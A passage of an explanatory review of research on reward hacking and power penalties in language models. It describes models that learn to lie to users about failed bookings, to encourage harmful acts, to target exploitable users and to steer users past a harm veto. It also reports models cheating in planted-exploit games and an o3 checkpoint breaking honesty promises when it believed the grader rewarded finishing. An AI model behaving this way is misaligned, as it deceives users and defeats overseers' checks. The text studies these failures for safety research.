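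- Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it in the short term.
- Politics: the user asks about a contested topic and likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, and in the advice setting it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the booking setting, users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

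At first, all the simulated users could be won over in these ways. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly gave harmful encouragement bad ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave it to them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

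The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, had little effect even when they made up 75% of the data. The second was a veto, in which the researchers dropped conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. Three versions of the veto used, respectively, a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. A fourth trained the model away from the vetoed conversations instead of dropping them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

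In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. But the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This got past the veto and avoided the bad rating for admitting an error. Williams and colleagues consider this behavior harder to detect than the lie, which the user would eventually discover.

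Much as with Ofria's limit on replication, the check removed the form of behaviour it detected, and selection favoured another form that served the same end. The model didn't need to know that a judge existed. In the version that trained the model away from vetoed conversations, the veto also worked much like a penalty. But it targeted harm rather than influence. Talking someone out of a flight is also a very small amount of power, and nobody measured how much influence the model had over users before and after.

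The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, also measured most of the behaviours in the study. It could identify the steering when the researchers asked about it specifically, but it let many of the same conversations through when deciding what to veto, so the failure depended at least partly on what they asked the judge. The cause was different in the therapy and politics settings, where the veto removed most of the harmful conversations but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

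Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did little to reveal the harmful behavior. Scores often stayed the same after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they matched the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores but did not make the model much less harmful in the therapy setting.

The main limitation is that language models simulated all the users. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because only a few real people would need to reward such behaviour. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

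### Counting exploits among current models

The catalogues of striking cases didn't include how many opportunities to cheat the models had, so they couldn't be used to calculate a rate. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made this possible by planting the opportunities themselves. They gave 12 language models 21 text games and a simulated file system that contained ways to cheat. A program recorded whenever a model used one, so the count didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Each model played every game in five series of three rounds, and a series counted as cheating if the model cheated at least once.

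| Planted opportunity | Average over models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Insert text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2%. The behavior in the last row comes closest to gaining influence over another agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of it. A model's rate for one kind of cheating didn't predict its rate for another, so a low score on the available tests is weak evidence of how a model would handle a kind of exploit that nobody has planted.

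In separate experiments on a few of the games, models mostly cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them not to cheat reduced the rate for every model but didn't bring it to zero. Over ten rounds of a word game, a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again.

These rates describe behaviour where an exploit is known to exist and is fairly easy to find, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. For two of the four opportunities, opening a file was enough to count, which a model might do just to be thorough. Roth and colleagues also didn't train the models against any penalty, so the study doesn't show how often training would teach them to evade a limit.

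### Do models act on what they think is rewarded?

Turner's objection to the subagent loopholes was that trained agents need not seek reward, so they would have to find a loophole by chance during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether language models act on their beliefs about the grader, the program that scores them.

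Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The first copy would keep its promise more often than the second if the model followed the leadership's preferences, and less often if it followed the grader's.

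The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training for ability, without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the change came mainly from the documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded. In another experiment, on choices of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary open model, and 86 points for a version trained to exploit flawed tests.

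The results don't describe the released o3, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. But they make Turner's objection less reassuring. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could use what it had learned about a power penalty, and wouldn't have to find every loophole by accident. It might also stop limiting its pursuit of power wherever it believed the penalty didn't apply. Nobody has reported the same test with a power penalty.

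### Penalising the exploit itself

Beigi and colleagues tried to work out what a trained model had learned to pursue and then to penalise the bad part. They compared its answers with those of the original model and fitted a reward function that would explain the change. They split this function into many small features, marked the ones that were unusually active in known examples of exploitation, and retrained the model on

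reward = clean part − η · exploiting part

where η is a penalty weight. In the test with a known true reward, the gap between proxy and true score fell from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.42 for the KL penalty and 1.32 for a length penalty. The true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

This is the best result of its kind among these studies, but the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so somebody must already have noticed the exploit. The "exploiting part" is also a learned proxy, and a model trained against it long enough might find a form of exploitation that the proxy doesn't detect. Beigi and colleagues don't report testing this. To apply the method to a power penalty, the designer would first need examples of agents that had gained power while their measured power stayed low.

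### What developers say about power

The main documents in which developers describe how their models should behave contain written principles about power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training examples and to rank possible answers. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to treat avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources as goals in their own right. Neither document describes subtracting a measured amount of power from a reward, but companies don't publish every detail of their training, so one of them could still use such a penalty.

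When a model ranks answers by a written principle and the ranking is used for training, the principle becomes a judged reward, with the same weaknesses as the judges described above. A judge that reads a transcript would probably detect an agent requesting control of a server, but it might miss an agent keeping a password it found during another task. Penalising a model's statements about its intentions can also leave its behaviour unchanged.
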